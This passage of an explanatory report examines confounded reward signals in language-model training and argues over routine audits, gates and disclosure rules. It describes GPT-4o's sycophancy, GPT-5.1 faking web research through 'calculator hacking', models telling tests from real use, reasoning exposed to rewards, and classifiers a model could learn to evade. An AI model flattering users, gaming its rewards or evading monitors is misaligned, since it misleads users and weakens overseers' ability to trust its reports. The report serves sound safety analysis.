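On these assumptions, people's time costs four to about a hundred times as much as the computing. The agent-safety audit was cheap partly because Demirkiran and Ernstberger skipped the blinded check of their edits. Without that check, it remains unclear whether Haiku's response was a fault. AI judges could take over some of the review, but a judge biased toward lists would be unreliable at checking edits that add them.

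Checking a repair takes even more work, because the developer has to optimise against two rewards and measure the outputs from each. Best-of-N selection limits this work.

### Incidents traced to a rewarded correlate

The best-documented failures come from OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the adjustments together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy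 in check. Auditing each signal separately could therefore have missed the problem.

The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured approval, much like the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, which none of the company's release tests specifically measured. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative.

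A second case shows how a harmless confound can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing number of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional playful style, made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

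To find the cause, OpenAI compared training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21 (16 of 21). If the datasets were independent and the reward were equally likely to favour either kind of response in each, it would favour the creature words in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely. The compared responses may also have differed in other ways, so replacing only the creature words and scoring the responses again would be a stricter test.

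The reward applied only under the Nerdy personality, yet the use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made these words more common and the model's outputs then became training data. By the time the company found the cause, GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it still had to add an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

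The third case, "calculator hacking", involved deception. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. A training bug caused this by rewarding superficial use of web tools, which normally accompanies real research. Williams and colleagues found afterwards that an automated audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. Their method takes real conversations with an earlier model, generates the next response with the new model, and searches the results for unfamiliar misbehaviour.

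The same method also avoids a common confound in safety evaluations, which is that the model can tell it is being tested. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of records from standard evaluations as tests, largely because of cues such as exam-style questions, but only about 5% of both real and simulated conversations. The method's forecasts of how often a misbehaviour would occur were less dependable. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. The successful detection is also only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

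Routine checks can also catch engineering errors that aren't confounds in the data. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a fault that exposed about 8% of chains of thought, a model's written reasoning, to the reward function. Rewarding a model based on its reasoning can teach it to make that reasoning look acceptable. The fault affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anybody noticed, and a separate fault had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. An automatic check of what the reward function receives could have caught both faults.

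### What laboratories disclose

OpenAI's accounts explain particular failures in useful detail but reveal little about routine practice. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI doesn't give the relative weights of its reward signals or an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For the creature words, it doesn't report how strongly the reward favored them, or how many other words or reward signals it tested. OpenAI doesn't say in either account whether it routinely tests preference data for simple features that predict the labels, so an outsider can't tell whether such audits are rare or just unpublished.

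Anthropic publishes some information about its training checks. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on evaluating training environments, monitoring training data and "Goodharting", which means optimising a measure until it no longer tracks the goal. A revised version clarified that Anthropic had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system, against deliberate attempts to defeat it. Without such details, readers can easily mistake a partial check for a complete one.

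### Rules and guidance

The closest legal requirement is Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the data used to build high-risk AI systems. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data governance must cover labelling, "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data should measure, and gaps in the data. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take measures against those biases.

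Writing down the construct would help meet the duty about assumptions, and testing simple features would be a sensible way to look for biases. But the article doesn't prescribe label predictability tests, paired edits or any other method. A preference for bold type would probably fall outside its list of harmful biases. The article places special emphasis on systems whose outputs influence later inputs, as in the loop that spread the creature words. It applies only to high-risk uses, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

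The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I. The Annex III rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but amendments postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments also give developers more freedom to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which could help auditors who need to know raters' or users' demographic groups.

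The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns on its page about cheating in evaluations that models can find loopholes in their tasks. It advises developers to design training tasks carefully so that models don't converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This advice concerns loopholes in tasks more than features that predict labels, but a confounded reward can create such a loophole.

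Researchers have also written checklists for construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) provides one for language model benchmarks. Yu and colleagues provide another for safety benchmarks and recommend that each benchmark list the risks it leaves out. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 specify which risks they cover. Of the 36 that distinguish levels of harm, only 14 give a principled reason for the levels.

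### The arguments over routine audits

The case for routine audits starts with how easily confounds go unnoticed. Movva and colleagues argue that practitioners lack a clear understanding of what their feedback data encodes, and ordinary tests on similar data reward the same shortcuts. A dataset or reward can also affect several generations of models, so a problem is cheaper to fix early. Auditing pays for itself on average if

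p × d × L > C

where p is the chance of a serious confound, d is the chance that the audit finds it and leads to a fix, L is the loss that the fix prevents, and C is the cost of the audit, including time spent on false alarms. If an audit costs $3,000 and has one chance in 50 of preventing a serious failure, it pays when the failure would cost more than $150,000. Withdrawing a widely used model could easily cost that much. For a small research dataset, the sum may justify only an afternoon's check of the labels.

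Most of an audit's alarms may be false. Suppose an audit examines 100 features, of which ten are harmful confounds. If it flags eight of those and 10% of the other 90, nine of its 17 alarms are false. OpenAI's search for creature words, for example, also flagged "frog", but most uses of that word were legitimate. False alarms do little harm if they only lead to a review, as this one did, but they can do a lot if every alarm stops training or a program automatically deletes the flagged examples.

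A more serious objection is that removing predictive features discards real preferences. Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight a preference model gave to criteria people can put into words, the more it lost of the preferences they can't. The reverse didn't happen. Even in mathematics, stated criteria left 8% to 26% of the shared preference unexplained, depending on the task. Auditors can name only some of what makes an answer good, so pressure to justify every predictive feature would favour qualities that are easy to describe. This is a strong argument against automatic removal but a weaker one against measurement, which leaves the data unchanged and can show that a suspicious feature deserves its weight.

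Checklists can also create false confidence. Of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues, 170 cover only predefined, well-understood risks, and just two cover entirely unforeseen ones. A passed audit could be just as narrow, and managers might use it to dismiss a tester's vague worry, much as good test results were given more weight than testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Listing what nobody tested helps only if the person who approves a release reads the list. Planting a known confound, as with the discovery tools, gives better evidence than a passed checklist. Open-ended searches of realistic outputs can also find problems that aren't on any checklist, as the calculator case suggests.

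Finally, the tested features may become targets. A developer who knows that an audit measures length, lists and sentiment can balance those three and ignore everything else. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest keeping some test groups hidden and regularly reformatting the test items without changing their meaning, though they haven't tested these defences. The risk is greater if the audit becomes part of the reward, because the model then learns to satisfy it. Anthropic faced this problem with a classifier that monitors training environments, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company modified the classifier so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade it. Publishing the method while keeping some of the test data private seems a reasonable compromise, but outsiders then need another way to verify the results.

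### A gate, a reporting duty or audits on suspicion

The objections weigh differently against the three main ways to organise audits.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory gate: no training or release without an audit | Prevents harm before it occurs | False alarms cause delays, and a pass mark becomes a target |
| Reporting duty: publish what the audit tested and found | Lets outsiders compare and challenge the results | Doesn't stop anybody from ignoring them |
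| Audit on suspicion | Spends reviewers' time on likely problems | Starts late and misses what nobody notices |

The creature words show the weakness of auditing only when someone suspects a problem. OpenAI measured the rise in their use in November 2025 but didn't find it especially alarming, and it found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training. A routine comparison of the words in high-scoring and low-scoring responses might have identified the reward responsible earlier. Someone must also have the authority to act on a suspicion. In the GPT-4o case, testers had raised doubts before release, so requiring them to report doubts would not by itself have prevented the launch. A release gate would have helped only if it had included a test for sycophancy or given real weight to the testers' judgment.

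Gates are practical when they cover only part of the work. For security reasons, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most have since resumed, but some remain paused until people can review them. A confound gate could work the same way, holding back a suspect reward signal or dataset while the rest of training continues.

On this evidence, the cheap checks on labels and crude rules should be routine for any dataset or evaluation that other people will rely on, and publishers should report the results. These checks take hours, need little or no paid computing, and don't require removing any features. Paired edits with human review are worth doing when a cheap check flags a possible problem, or when the model will control consequential actions. Requiring an audit before use is easiest to justify for rewards used to train widely used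 models and for evaluations used to decide whether a system is safe to release. The requirement should be a completed audit and a reasoned decision, not a passing score, because no study has established what level of label predictability is acceptable.
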